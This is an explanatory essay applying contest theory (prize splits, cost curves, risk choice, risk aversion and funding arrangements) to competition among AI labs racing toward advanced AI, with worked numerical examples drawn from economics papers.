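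The draft includes an example with three contestants whose costs per unit are constant and equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Scaling its formulas to a pot of 100 gives these efforts:

| | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with a cost of 0.5 | 155 | 61 |
| Lab with a cost of 0.75 | 30 | 42 |
| Average over all possible labs | 45 | 39 |

In equilibrium, more able labs always put in more effort. With a single prize, the most able lab has to beat both rivals, but with two equal prizes it only has to avoid coming last, so it puts in much less effort. A lab of middling ability is unlikely to come first but has a good chance of coming second, so the second prize makes it put in more effort.

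Moldovanu and Sela prove that, when marginal costs are constant, moving money from the first prize to the second always reduces the ablest labs' effort by more than it raises the others'. They first work out how much effort each type of lab adds for an extra unit of first prize and for an extra unit of second prize. If all labs had the same costs, the gains and losses from moving the money would cancel out. But the labs that reduce their effort are those with the lowest costs per unit of effort, so total effort falls. The proof works for any distribution of ability.

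Rising marginal costs weaken the argument for a single prize. The most capable labs are already working so hard that another unit of effort would be very expensive. Weakening their incentive therefore reduces their effort only slightly, while the same incentive produces more effort from a lab that is doing less. Moldovanu and Sela give an exact test for whether this is enough to justify a second prize. The test starts with a single prize and moves a little of the money to second place. It weights the resulting change in each type of lab's incentive by how much effort that lab would add or drop in response, then averages over all labs. If the average is positive, two prizes produce more total effort than one.

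In a version of the paper's example where costs rise with the square of effort, the best split between two prizes is about 63 to 37. Under the paper's formulas, this split raises total effort by only about 4% compared with a single prize. The most able lab possible cuts its effort by a quarter, while a lab in the middle of the cost range raises its effort by 14%. Someone who worries about how soon the leading lab will build a dangerous system might prefer this split, even though the labs do more work in total.

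Moldovanu and Sela also considered entry fees, which keep weaker contestants out. In their example with rising costs, a second prize was still useful even though a fee could exclude the contestants it encourages most. An organiser using a single prize did best by charging no fee, and did better still by offering two prizes.

They also note that two equal prizes minimise total effort when marginal costs are constant and there can be at most two prizes. In the table above, this would lower the average total from 136 to 116, a much smaller reduction than paying every lab the same would produce.

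### Why sharper competition can discourage equal labs

A single prize can discourage effort even without private information. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) finds that more unequal prizes always discourage effort among equal contestants with rising marginal costs. The model also assumes that the contest is all-pay and that contestants know each other's costs, according to the abstract of a talk on the same work (Strack, 2017).

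The central argument, from a preliminary draft of *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023), starts from the fact that equal labs in an all-pay auction make no profit on average. If n labs compete for a pot of V, each wins V/n on average, so each also spends V/n on average. This holds for every division of the pot that gives the last lab nothing.

More unequal prizes make very high efforts more attractive and middling efforts less so, so labs spread their efforts more widely. When marginal costs are rising, this makes the same average effort more expensive. Suppose x units of effort cost x²/100. A steady effort of 50 costs 25, but a coin toss between 0 and 100 units, which also averages 50, costs 50 on average. Since the labs' average spending can't change, their average effort has to fall. When marginal costs are falling, spreading effort saves money, so average effort rises.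 When they are constant, the way prizes are divided doesn't affect average effort.

With this cost rule, three labs and a pot of 100, each lab puts in an average of 50 units of effort when there is a single prize. If the organiser instead pays 50 to each of the top two labs, the average rises to 55.5. Total effort rises from 150 to 167, but the labs' total spending stays at 100, so an observer who tracked only their budgets would miss the change.

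Two equal prizes raise total effort compared with a single prize, but they lower the highest of the three efforts from an average of 75 to 67. A single prize produces more very low efforts and more very high ones, and the highest effort determines how far the leading lab gets. If the danger comes from whichever lab is ahead, two equal prizes could therefore be safer than one.

Fang and colleagues also found that adding contestants discouraged individual effort, but total effort can still rise. With the same cost rule and a single prize, going from two labs to five lowers each lab's average effort from 66.7 units to 33.3 but raises the total from 133 to 167.

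*Effort-Maximizing Contests* finds that in larger contests where marginal costs rise from zero, it is best to spread the prizes among nearly all contestants. Fang and colleagues drew practical lessons for schools and employers, such as softer grading curves and promotion contests within a division instead of across the whole firm.

Rising marginal costs don't make splitting the prize raise effort in every contest. In the lottery contest between three labs, adding the cost rule x²/100 gives an effort of 33.3 each for a single prize and 30.7 for the 80–20 split. Luck already makes the result unpredictable, so the labs have no need to randomise, and a larger first prize makes them work harder. Splitting the pot raises the effort of equal labs in the all-pay auction because luck plays no part there, so the labs have to randomise.

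### When labs choose how much risk to take

A lab chooses its approach as well as its effort. It can improve a method it knows will work, or try one that might either fail completely or put it far ahead of the other labs. Kim and colleagues add this choice to the contest Fang and colleagues studied. Risk here means uncertainty about how good a lab's result will be, not danger to the public.

Their example is a contest that a British railway held in 1829 to find the best locomotive. One entry, *Cycloped*, was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, might have been extraordinarily powerful but might also have failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won.

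In the model, each lab chooses an effort level, then can add any amount of luck for free, as long as the luck averages zero and the result can't be negative. The prizes go to the labs with the best results, and again the last-place lab gets nothing.

Suppose a lab wants a result of 0 or 100 with equal probability, and effort costs x²/100 as before. It could choose at random between 0 and 100 units of effort, at an average cost of 50. It could also put in 50 units and choose an approach that is equally likely to fail or to double its result, which costs only 25. If marginal costs rise with effort, every lab prefers steady effort with a risky approach. If they fall, varying the effort costs less, so the lab has no reason to choose a risky approach.

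This removes the mechanism behind Fang and colleagues' result. Unequal prizes still make labs want widely spread results, but they no longer need occasional, very costly bursts of effort to get them. Kim and colleagues express this through the "virtual cost", the lowest cost of producing a given spread of results. The marginal virtual cost never rises, whatever the shape of the original costs, so the conditions are similar to those in which a single prize does best.

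If marginal costs rise throughout, the division of the pot has no effect on effort at all. In equilibrium, a lab that raises its effort by 1% raises its average winnings by 1% too. Average winnings start at V/n, so the lab keeps adding effort until

x × marginal cost = V/n

The sizes of the individual prizes don't appear in this equation. With three labs, the cost rule x²/100 and a pot of 100, each lab puts in 40.8 units under any split that leaves the last lab with nothing. The complete results for this example are:

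| | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort per lab, no choice of risk | 50 | 55.5 |
| Average effort per lab, free choice of risk | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Average best result, no choice of risk | 75 | 67 |
| Average best result, free choice of risk | 73 | 55 |

Labs put in less effort under both splits when they are free to gamble, and their total spending falls from 100 to 50. With a single prize, though, the best result is almost as good as before. The fall in effort would therefore do little to delay the first very powerful AI unless the prize were also split.

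In 2023, Kim and colleagues claimed that winner-take-all maximises effort whatever the shape of the cost function, subject to mild technical assumptions. Their 2025 draft limits the claim to cost functions with at most one inflexion point, where marginal costs switch from rising to falling or vice versa. They expect the result to hold more generally and have found no counterexample, but they haven't proved it. In both drafts, winner-take-all only ties with other splits when marginal costs rise throughout.

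That tie makes the result fragile if taking or avoiding risk is costly. In the 2025 draft, when marginal costs rise throughout and taking risks is costly, winner-take-all becomes the worst division for effort, and rewarding everyone except the last lab becomes the best. If avoiding risk is costly instead, winner-take-all is strictly best. Either could be true of AI labs, since testing a new approach at full scale may take an enormous training run, but making results dependable also takes money. When marginal costs fall over part of the range, winner-take-all usually has a clear advantage, which a small cost of risk is unlikely to overturn.

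Some field evidence suggests that competition affects which approach contestants choose. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied commercial logo design contests and found that stronger competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but heavy competition made them stop investing altogether. The first finding fits Kim and colleagues' account of why contestants take risks. The second suggests that contestants may not always respond to tougher competition by taking more risks, though a designer can abandon a logo far more easily than a lab can abandon AI.

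### Which division draws the most effort

For risk-neutral labs, these checks identify the division of a fixed pot that draws the most total effort:

1. Check whether the labs receive prizes by rank or shares in proportion to effort. Proportional shares produce the same effort as a winner-take-all lottery contest, so switching between them changes nothing.
2. Count the labs that would find it worthwhile to compete. If there are only two, a single prize draws the most effort. For equal labs with a cost of 1 per unit, total effort is half the prize gap in a lottery contest and averages the whole gap in an all-pay auction.
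3. With three or more labs, check whether marginal costs rise. If they are constant or falling, choose a single prize. Equal labs with constant costs in an all-pay auction are a tie, provided that the last lab gets nothing.
4. If marginal costs rise, check how much luck there is. In the lottery contest between equal labs, a single prize still wins. If effort alone decides the ranking, splitting the pot draws more effort from equal labs, and may do so from labs with private abilities, depending on Moldovanu and Sela's test.
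5. If effort alone would decide the ranking but labs can also choose riskier approaches at no cost, return to a single prize. It ties with other splits if marginal costs rise throughout. If taking risks is expensive, splitting the pot can win again.

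## How risk aversion changes effort for a single prize

In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, two equal, risk-neutral labs spend 25 each. Risk-averse labs in the same contest could spend less, the same or more, depending mainly on whether they are also prudent and on who covers the loser's spending.

### Two opposing forces

A risk-averse lab has a reason to spend less, because it pays for its effort whether or not it wins, and a reason to spend more, because effort makes losing less likely. *Risk aversion and prudence in contests* (Sahm, 2017) calls these the gambling effect and the effect of self-protection.

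In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found no single answer to whether the more risk-averse competitor could have the better chance of winning when losers bear their costs in full. Two years later, according to Sahm, Kai Konrad and Harris Schlesinger found that risk aversion could either raise or lower total effort among equal competitors.

Part of the ambiguity arises because effort can either widen or narrow the spread of a lab's possible results. If a lab has a chance p of winning a prize V, the variance is p(1 − p)V². This is largest when p is 50%, so effort makes an underdog's position riskier and a favourite's safer. With a prize of 100, raising the chance of winning from 30% to 40% increases the variance from 2,100 to 2,400, while raising it from 60% to 70% reduces the variance from 2,400 to 2,100.

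When a lab's chance of winning is exactly 50%, a little more effort leaves the variance of its wealth unchanged. Sahm uses this to construct a contest in which risk aversion has no effect on effort. One lab is risk-neutral, and the other has a quadratic utility function, so it cares only about the average and variance of its wealth. For a prize of 100, both spend 25.

### Why prudence settles the matter for equal labs

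Treich (2010), in *Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games*, shows that equal labs that are both risk-averse and prudent spend less than risk-neutral labs would, however many there are. The result holds for the lottery rule and for other contest success functions that meet some standard conditions. With only two labs, risk-averse labs that are not prudent don't spend less than risk-neutral ones.

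The reason is visible in the condition that each lab's effort must satisfy in equilibrium, which Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, reproduce from Treich's paper. A lab starts with wealth w and ends with w + V − x if it wins or w − x if it loses. Write u for its utility, u′ for the slope of its utility curve, and p′ for the amount that one more unit of effort adds to its chance of winning. With n equal labs, the condition is

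p′ × [u(w + V − x) − u(w − x)] = (1/n) × u′(w + V − x) + (1 − 1/n) × u′(w − x)

The left side is the benefit of another unit of effort, which is a slightly better chance of winning. The right side is the cost, which is one unit of money that the lab gives up whether it wins or loses. That unit matters more to a loser than to a winner, and the lab expects to win only once in n times.

In a lottery contest between equal labs, p′ is (n − 1)/(n²x). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

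x = V(n − 1)/n² × (average slope between losing and winning) / (expected slope after the contest)

Everything before the second multiplication sign is the effort of a risk-neutral lab. Risk aversion matters only through the ratio of the two slopes.

If two labs are equally likely to win, and each lab's utility curve has a slope of 2 if it loses and 1 if it wins, the expected slope is 1.5. With quadratic utility, the slope falls at a constant rate as wealth rises, so its average between the two outcomes is also 1.5. The ratio of the average slope to the expected slope is then 1, and each lab spends 25. For a prudent lab, the slope falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the average is lower. If it is 1.4, effort falls to 23.3. For an imprudent lab, the average might be 1.6, and effort would rise to 26.7.

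With three labs, each loses two times in three, which raises the expected slope to 1.67. Even without prudence, when the slope falls steadily, effort drops from 22.2 to 20. With ten labs, it drops from 9 to 7.1. Risk aversion alone now discourages effort, because each lab is more likely to lose than to win, and so more likely to need the money it has spent. Prudence reduces effort further, while strong imprudence could reverse the effect.

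Real labs don't have equal chances. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) extends Treich's result to unequal competitors, provided that none of them has more than a 50% chance of winning. A lab with a better than even chance makes its position safer by adding effort, so risk aversion may lead it to spend more. The theorem is therefore less useful for a race with a clear leader than for one among several close rivals.

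It also compares risk-averse labs only with risk-neutral ones. If labs that are already risk-averse become more so, their effort does not necessarily fall further. Sahm proves that it does fall for two equal labs if their prudence (aversion to downside risk) also increases. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of equal labs, using stricter definitions of increases in risk aversion and prudence.

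Risk aversion can also leave the number of competitors undetermined. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, scaled here to a prize of 100, ten identical labs have quadratic utility. In one equilibrium, all ten labs spend about 5.6 each. In another, three spend 18.4 each and the other seven spend nothing. Total effort is about the same in both, at 56 and 55, compared with 90 for ten risk-neutral labs.

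### When labs spend first and win later

The theorem assumes that the spending and the prize come at the same time, but in research the spending usually comes years earlier. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, put effort in one period and the prize in the next, and found that risk aversion then lowers effort whether or not the lab is prudent. This holds as long as the lab's first-period wealth before spending is no larger than its second-period wealth without the prize.

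In this model, a lab pays for its effort in an earlier period, when it has less money than it will have later, even if it loses. Its marginal utility of money is therefore higher when it pays than at any wealth level between losing and winning, and the utility it gives up by paying doesn't depend on whether it wins. If two equal labs have constant absolute risk aversion of r = 0.02, the same wealth in both periods and no preference for earlier money over later money, each spends only about 9 competing for a prize of 100.

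The condition on wealth matters, because if each lab had 100 more in the first period than in the second, it would spend about 38 on effort, more than a risk-neutral lab. Effort would be its only way to move money into the second period, when it has less. A lab that has just raised a record sum could be in this position, but a real lab can also save the money, which Menegatti's model doesn't allow.

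### A formula for two cautious labs

Constant absolute risk aversion gives exact answers when spending and prize arrive together. It implies prudence, so Treich's theorem applies, and Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium. For two equal labs in a lottery contest, the condition above simplifies to

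x = tanh(rV/2) / (2r)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. As r approaches zero, the formula therefore approaches V/4, the effort of a risk-neutral lab.

For n labs, the method Cornes and Hartley use gives a total effort of (n − 1)/(nβ − r), where β stands for r/(1 − exp(−rV)). With a prize of 100, the results are:

| r | Each of two labs spends | Total effort, two labs | Total effort, ten labs |
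|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 23.1 | 46.2 | 60.7 |
| 0.02 | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 19.9 |

A lab with r = 0.01 is quite cautious, as it would accept a sure 38 instead of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Yet when two labs compete, it spends only 8% less than a risk-neutral lab would. The number of labs makes more difference. Going from two labs to ten raises total effort by 80% if they are risk-neutral, by 12% if r is 0.02 and by less than 1% if r is 0.05. Breaking up a large lab or helping a new one to start would therefore hardly speed up a race among very cautious labs.

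### A ceiling on total effort

Since tanh never exceeds 1, two labs together never spend more than 1/r, however large the prize. At r = 0.02 the ceiling is 50. They spend 38.1 in total for a prize of 100, 49.8 for a prize of 300 and almost exactly 50 for a prize of 1,000, for which risk-neutral labs would spend 500. The ceiling is the same for any number of labs.

For a risk-neutral lab, an almost infinite prize for building AGI first would justify almost any spending on the race, because the lab's effort grows in proportion to the prize. This does not hold for a lab with constant absolute risk aversion. Its utility function, −exp(−r × wealth), can never rise above zero, so even an infinite prize adds only a limited amount of utility, while the utility the lab can lose has no limit. At r = 0.02, a loss of 50 makes the next unit of money about 2.7 times as valuable to the lab, and a loss of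 100 makes it 7.4 times as valuable.

The ceiling depends on this particular utility function. If utility is instead the logarithm of wealth, a lab with a wealth of 50 is about as averse to small gambles as one with r = 0.02. Against an equal rival, it spends 18.2 for a prize of 100, close to the 19.0 in the table. For a prize of 1,000, it spends 33.5 instead of 25, but if its wealth is also ten times larger, it spends 182. With logarithmic utility, a lab's spending is limited by its wealth, so it can increase the limit by raising more money.

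March and Sahm found in numerical simulations that risk aversion usually has a considerably smaller effect when it weakens as contestants grow richer, as it does with logarithmic utility. In general, a huge prize doesn't by itself justify huge spending. The amount it justifies depends on how much the lab values the last part of the prize, which nobody has measured for an AI lab.

### Labs with different attitudes to risk

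Labs probably don't share one attitude to risk. Cornes and Hartley show that, when absolute risk aversion is constant and the labs are otherwise identical, the less cautious one spends more and wins more often. Their method gives these results for a lab with r = 0.02 and a risk-neutral rival:

| Prize | Cautious lab spends | Risk-neutral lab spends | Total effort | Cautious lab's chance of winning |
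|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 5% |

Total effort is almost as low when one lab is risk-averse as when both are. For the larger prize, a risk-neutral lab would spend 250 against another risk-neutral lab, but against a risk-averse one it spends only 47.5, because that is enough to win 95% of the time.

The ceiling on spending no longer holds when a second risk-neutral lab enters. The two risk-neutral labs compete with each other and spend 250 each for the prize of 1,000, while the cautious lab drops out. The cautious lab also stays out for a prize of 100, because the other two spend a total of 50 and a lab with r = 0.02 competes only if total effort is below 43.2.

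As more labs enter, the less risk-averse ones generally drive out the more risk-averse ones. Cornes and Hartley show that total effort can approach the full value of the prize even if every lab is risk-averse, provided that the newcomers include labs ever closer to risk-neutral. An observer who judged the race by the average caution of all AI companies could badly underestimate the effort in it, because the companies still racing would be the least cautious.

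Cautious labs stay in the race if the first units of effort are so productive that even a tiny budget buys a worthwhile chance of winning. This seems unlikely for frontier AI, where the first step may be a very expensive training run, but a small lab with an original idea might be an exception.

Greater ability can offset greater risk aversion, but a very large prize may still select the less risk-averse lab over the abler one. Suppose, in March and Sahm's model, that each unit of the abler lab's effort counts double, but its r is 0.02 against its rival's 0.005. The abler lab then has a 72% chance of winning a prize of 100. The labs' chances are equal at a prize of about 212, and at 1,000 the less risk-averse lab has a 99% chance of winning. The abler lab would remain the favourite at any prize if the ratio of its ability to its rival's were at least as large as the ratio of their r values,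 which is 4 here.

### When the loser does not pay

So far, every lab has paid for its own effort whether it won or lost. Liu and colleagues study contests in which only the winner pays. Their main example is a young professional golfer whose sponsor covers all expenses in return for a share of any winnings, so a golfer with no winnings owes the sponsor nothing.

Effort then costs the golfer money only if he wins, and it still makes losing less likely. Liu and colleagues prove that, among equal competitors, risk aversion always raises effort in such contests, and greater risk aversion raises it further. Prudence doesn't affect this result, because a loser has the same wealth however much effort he made.

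Skaperdas and Gan also concluded that the more risk-averse competitor always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, which protects a loser from having to pay the full cost of its effort. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, if only the winner pays for its own effort, the lab with r = 0.02 puts in 44.8 and its risk-neutral rival puts in 35.7. The risk-averse lab then wins 56% of the time instead of 40%.

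A lab that raises money from investors is in a similar position to the golfer. Suppose that founders pay for effort by selling a share of the prize, and that risk-neutral investors insist on breaking even on average. If two labs each spend 25, each lab's investors get something back only half the time, so they must receive 50 when their lab wins, which equals the two labs' combined spending. This holds at any level of spending in a lottery contest, because a lab's chance of winning is its share of total effort. The founders therefore face the same choice as in another contest Liu and colleagues analyse, where the winner pays everybody's costs.

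For two equal labs and a prize of 100, each lab's effort under the three arrangements is:

| r | Each lab pays its own costs, win or lose | Only the winner pays, and only its own costs | Investors pay and break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 27.9 |
| 0.02 | 19.0 | 47.1 | 30.2 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 60.8 | 35.0 |

When investors break even, risk-neutral founders spend as if the money were their own, but cautious founders spend more. Selling shares has already protected them from the cost of losing, so their only remaining risk is missing the prize, and more effort reduces that risk. Investors who paid for the efforts in the middle column would get back only half their money on average, so that column fits labs whose backers underestimate the chance of losing.

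### Which case fits AI labs

The golfer's arrangement fits founders well if the race is winner-take-all and they fund it by selling shares. Their shares are worthless if the lab fails, whether it spent $10 billion or $100 billion, so raising more money leaves them worse off only if the lab wins, when they own a smaller part of a very valuable company. Risk-averse founders would then race harder than risk-neutral ones.

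If second place is valuable, selling shares costs the founders money even when they lose, because they own less of a valuable runner-up. Part of the cost then falls on losers, as it does when labs fund themselves, so risk aversion is less likely to increase effort. The current valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this case is more realistic for the commercial race. But a founder who believes the race to AGI will have a single winner may still behave like the golfer.

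Companies such as Google and Meta are closer to the ordinary model because they pay for much of their AI work out of profits from other businesses, so their shareholders bear the loss if the work fails. Risk aversion should reduce such a company's effort if the company is also prudent. However, many of these shareholders own hundreds of other companies and may want each one to be nearly risk-neutral.

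Debt can also work like the golfer's contract. A lab that borrows and then fails may default, so only a successful lab repays in full. Lenders charge more interest if they foresee this. If they break even on average, a lab that would otherwise be left with nothing is in the same position as one that sold shares.

Actual spending suggests that the labs are either nearly risk-neutral or not bearing the full cost. In the model with constant absolute risk aversion, a lab that pays its own costs drops out before total effort reaches 1/r. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. If all of it counted as effort, every lab still in the race would need an r below about 0.0036 per billion dollars. Such a lab would value a coin toss for $100 billion or nothing at at least about $45 billion, close to the $50 billion at which a risk-neutral lab would value it. This calculation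 is rough because some of OpenAI's cash pays for serving customers, but even half as much effort would make the more cautious labs in the tables above drop out.

### What experiments have found

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt published the first part of what became Treich's theorem in 1991, for two competitors, and tested it in an experiment. According to Cornes and Hartley, the results were consistent with risk aversion reducing effort. Sahm notes that in most later experiments, more risk-averse subjects also spent less on average, and Menegatti quotes a 2015 survey with the same conclusion.

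These experiments don't show why risk-averse people spend less. Sahm suggests that prudence may be responsible, since risk-averse people also tend to be prudent. Menegatti argues that his model explains this better because it needs only risk aversion. But laboratory subjects usually spend their points and learn whether they have won in the same session, which is closer to the models where spending and the prize occur at the same time.

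It is also hard to tell whether risk aversion itself causes differences in effort, because experimenters can measure subjects' attitudes to risk but can't assign them at random. Someone who prefers safe choices may also care less about beating other people, and would then spend less for a reason unrelated to risk. Comparisons between men and women show this difficulty. Studies usually find women to be more risk-averse, yet March and Sahm cite one contest experiment in which women exerted less effort than men, even after controlling for risk aversion, and two in which they exerted more.

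March and Sahm's experiment tested risk aversion and ability together. They first gave each subject ten choices between a sure 180 points and a gamble for 400 points or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would switch to the gamble at the fifth choice, when its average payoff reaches 200 points, and a risk-averse person would switch later.

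The subjects then played 30 lottery contests in randomly matched pairs. In each contest, they had 600 points to spend and knew roughly how risk-averse their opponent was. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 contests and 1,000 in the last 10. In some sessions, the two opponents' efforts counted equally, while in others one opponent's effort counted double.

The larger prize makes an effect of risk aversion much easier to detect, and an experiment with only small prizes could easily miss it. A subject with constant absolute risk aversion might be indifferent at the seventh choice, where the gamble is worth 280 points on average. Under the formula for two equal labs, two such subjects would each spend about 46 points for the prize of 200, while risk-neutral subjects would spend 50. For the prize of 1,000, they would each spend about 93 points instead of 250.

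March and Sahm report that subjects won more often when their opponent was more risk-averse. A subject's own risk aversion helped if the subject was already likely to win, and hurt otherwise. This fits the idea that effort makes a favourite's position safer and an underdog's riskier. The larger prize raised the less risk-averse contestant's chance of winning, but when that contestant was also less able, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Such a contestant never became the favourite, even with 1,000 points at stake. March and Sahm suggest that a still larger prize might have changed this, but their experiment can't confirm it.

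The most common finding in contest experiments is that subjects spend considerably more than the equilibrium predicts. Risk aversion doesn't explain this, because prudent, risk-averse subjects should spend less than risk-neutral ones. Allowing for their caution makes the excess look even larger. Attitudes to risk may help explain why some subjects spend less than others, but something else must be raising the average.

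Subjects may enjoy winning for its own sake. If winning a 100-point prize feels as good as receiving another 60 points, two risk-neutral subjects will spend 40 each instead of 25. Careless mistakes could also raise average spending. In March and Sahm's experiment, a risk-neutral subject should spend 50 of the 600 available points when the prize is 200, which leaves far more room to overspend than to underspend. When the prize is 1,000, the subject should spend 250, and mistakes in the two directions should come closer to cancelling out.

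The two explanations have different implications for AI labs. A lab's finance staff and board can catch careless overspending, and they have more time to do so than a subject in an experiment. They would do much less to restrain a founder who badly wants to be first.

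## Splitting the prize among risk-averse labs

When the pot is fixed and labs are risk-neutral, a single prize usually draws the most total effort. Splitting the pot protects labs from ending up with nothing, which matters to them if they are risk-averse. Liu and Treich show that the effect on effort depends on how the pot is split. Labs that are equal, risk-averse and prudent put in more effort than they would for a single prize if the same effort can win them several smaller ones. If every loser receives a guaranteed payment out of the winner's prize, these labs may put in more or less effort than they would for a single prize.

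### Several prizes for the same effort

Liu and Treich give the examples of a new film, which can compete for several awards without being remade for each one, and athletes who train once for a whole season. An AI lab is in a similar position if it trains one general model and competes with it in separate markets, such as programming, medicine and customer service.

In the model, the organiser divides the pot into equal prizes and holds a separate draw for each. A lab's chance of winning each draw depends on the same efforts, and it may win all, some or none of the prizes.

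Suppose two equal labs, each with constant absolute risk aversion of r = 0.02, compete in a lottery contest for a pot of 100. With one prize, each lab is equally likely to win 100 or nothing. With two prizes of 50, each has a 25% chance of winning 100, a 50% chance of winning 50 and a 25% chance of winning nothing. Average winnings are 50 in both cases, but splitting the pot makes extreme results less likely, which is a form of insurance. If the labs were risk-neutral, each would spend 25 either way.

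With two prizes, each lab's effort in equilibrium satisfies

p′ × [u(both prizes) − u(no prize)] = ¼ u′(both prizes) + ½ u′(one prize) + ¼ u′(no prize)

As before, p′ is what one more unit of effort adds to the chance of winning, u is utility and u′ is its slope, both measured after the lab has paid for its effort. The left side is the benefit of another unit of effort, which with two labs is the same as for a single prize of 100. The right side is the cost of that unit, which changes when the prize is split.

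If the slope of a lab's utility is 1 when it wins nothing, then at r = 0.02 the slope is 0.37 when it wins 50 and 0.14 when it wins 100. With a single prize, the expected slope is the average of 1 and 0.14, or 0.57. With two prizes, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.14, or 0.47. A unit of effort therefore reduces each lab's expected utility by about 18% less than with a single prize, and effort rises from 19.0 to 23.1.

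For two labs, the increase comes entirely from prudence. With three or more, risk aversion also raises the benefit of effort. Each lab then wins any given prize less than half the time, so an extra win is more likely to be its only win than its second, and a risk-averse lab values the first 50 more than the second.

Dividing the pot further raises effort again. Under constant absolute risk aversion, ten prizes of 10 draw ten times the effort that a single prize of 10 would draw. This gives the following efforts for each of two labs:

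| r | One prize of 100 | Two of 50 | Four of 25 | Ten of 10 | Pot shared in proportion to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 19.0 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 25 |

With very many small prizes, luck averages out, and each lab's share of the winnings comes close to its share of total effort. Liu and Treich prove that, in the limit, the contest becomes a shared-prize contest, where each lab knows exactly what it will receive. The slope of its utility curve is then the same on both sides of the condition and cancels out, so each of the two labs spends 25, however risk-averse it is.

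These results assume that the draws are independent. Liu and Treich point out that this isn't always true in tennis, where the winner of one tournament sometimes withdraws from the next. In AI, the same lab might win every market at once because it has the best model. If a single draw decided both prizes of 50, the labs would face a winner-take-all contest again and spend 19.0 each. If there were an even chance of this, they would spend 20.9 each.

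The prizes should also be equal if the aim is to maximise effort. With independent prizes of 80 and 20, each lab spends 21.5, compared with 23.1 when the prizes are equal.

### Larger prizes, more labs and mixed attitudes to risk

Sharing the prize in proportion to effort makes a much larger difference when the prize is large. At r = 0.02, two labs in a winner-take-all contest never spend more than 50 in total, however large the prize is. If they share a prize of 1,000 in proportion to effort, they spend 500 in total.

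Splitting a large enough prize can greatly increase spending even by labs that seem close to risk-neutral. OpenAI's spending plans gave a rough upper limit on r of 0.0036 per billion dollars, as worked out earlier. Two labs with that r would each spend about $131 billion on a winner-take-all contest for $1 trillion, but $250 billion if they shared the trillion in proportion to effort.

The number of labs also matters more when they share the prize. At r = 0.02 and a pot of 100, going from two labs to ten raises total effort by 80% in a shared-prize contest, compared with 12% in a winner-take-all contest. Helping new labs start could therefore speed up a race considerably if cautious labs expect to share the market.

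Sharing the prize also keeps more risk-averse labs in the race. Against a risk-neutral rival, a lab with r = 0.02 has only a 5% chance of winning a single prize of 1,000. If the two labs instead share the prize in proportion to effort, each spends 250 and receives half. This stops the less risk-averse lab from dominating, but total effort is ten times higher than with a single winner, and a lab that is careful with money isn't necessarily careful with dangerous technology.

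### A guaranteed payment for losers

Liu and Treich's other way of splitting the pot is to promise every loser the same payment. If there are two labs and the loser receives a, the winner receives V − a. Each lab starts with wealth w and spends x, and its effort in equilibrium satisfies

p′ × [u(w + V − a − x) − u(w + a − x)] = ½ u′(w + V − a − x) + ½ u′(w + a − x)

The payment narrows the gap between winning and losing, which reduces the benefit of effort on the left-hand side. It may also reduce the cost on the right-hand side. Spending on effort hurts the loser less because the payment leaves it with more money, and if the lab is prudent, this outweighs the extra hurt to the winner, which has less.

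Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function. The worked examples below use a pot of 100 and compare risk-neutral labs, labs with constant absolute risk aversion, and labs whose utility is −1/wealth. Labs of the last type start with a wealth of 20, so a coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth only about 14 to them. They become less risk-averse as they grow richer.

| Loser receives | Winner receives | Effort, risk-neutral | Effort, r = 0.02 | Effort, utility −1/wealth |
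|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 15 | 13.4 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 60 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The figures in the last column can be checked by hand. In a lottery contest between two equal labs, p′ is 1/(4x). If A is the loser's final wealth and B the winner's, the condition for utility −1/wealth becomes

x = (B − A) × A × B / [2(A² + B²)]

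Suppose the loser receives 20 and each lab spends 9.1. The loser then ends with 30.9 and the winner with 90.9. Putting these figures into the right side of the equation gives about 9.1, so spending 9.1 each is the equilibrium.

Guaranteeing each lab a payment of 20 is like adding 20 to its wealth and holding a winner-take-all contest for 60. Under constant absolute risk aversion, only the smaller prize affects effort, so effort always falls. For the labs with utility −1/wealth, the extra wealth alone would raise effort from 6.0 to 10.8. The smaller prize then lowers it to 9.1, still about 50% more than without the guaranteed payment.

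Liu and Treich give a test for whether moving a little more money to the loser raises effort. With two labs and utility −1/wealth, it raises effort only if the winner ends up with more than about 2.9 times the loser's wealth. In the example, the winner ends up with eight times the loser's wealth when the loser receives nothing, so a small payment would raise effort. When the loser receives 30, the winner has only about twice as much, and a larger payment would reduce effort.

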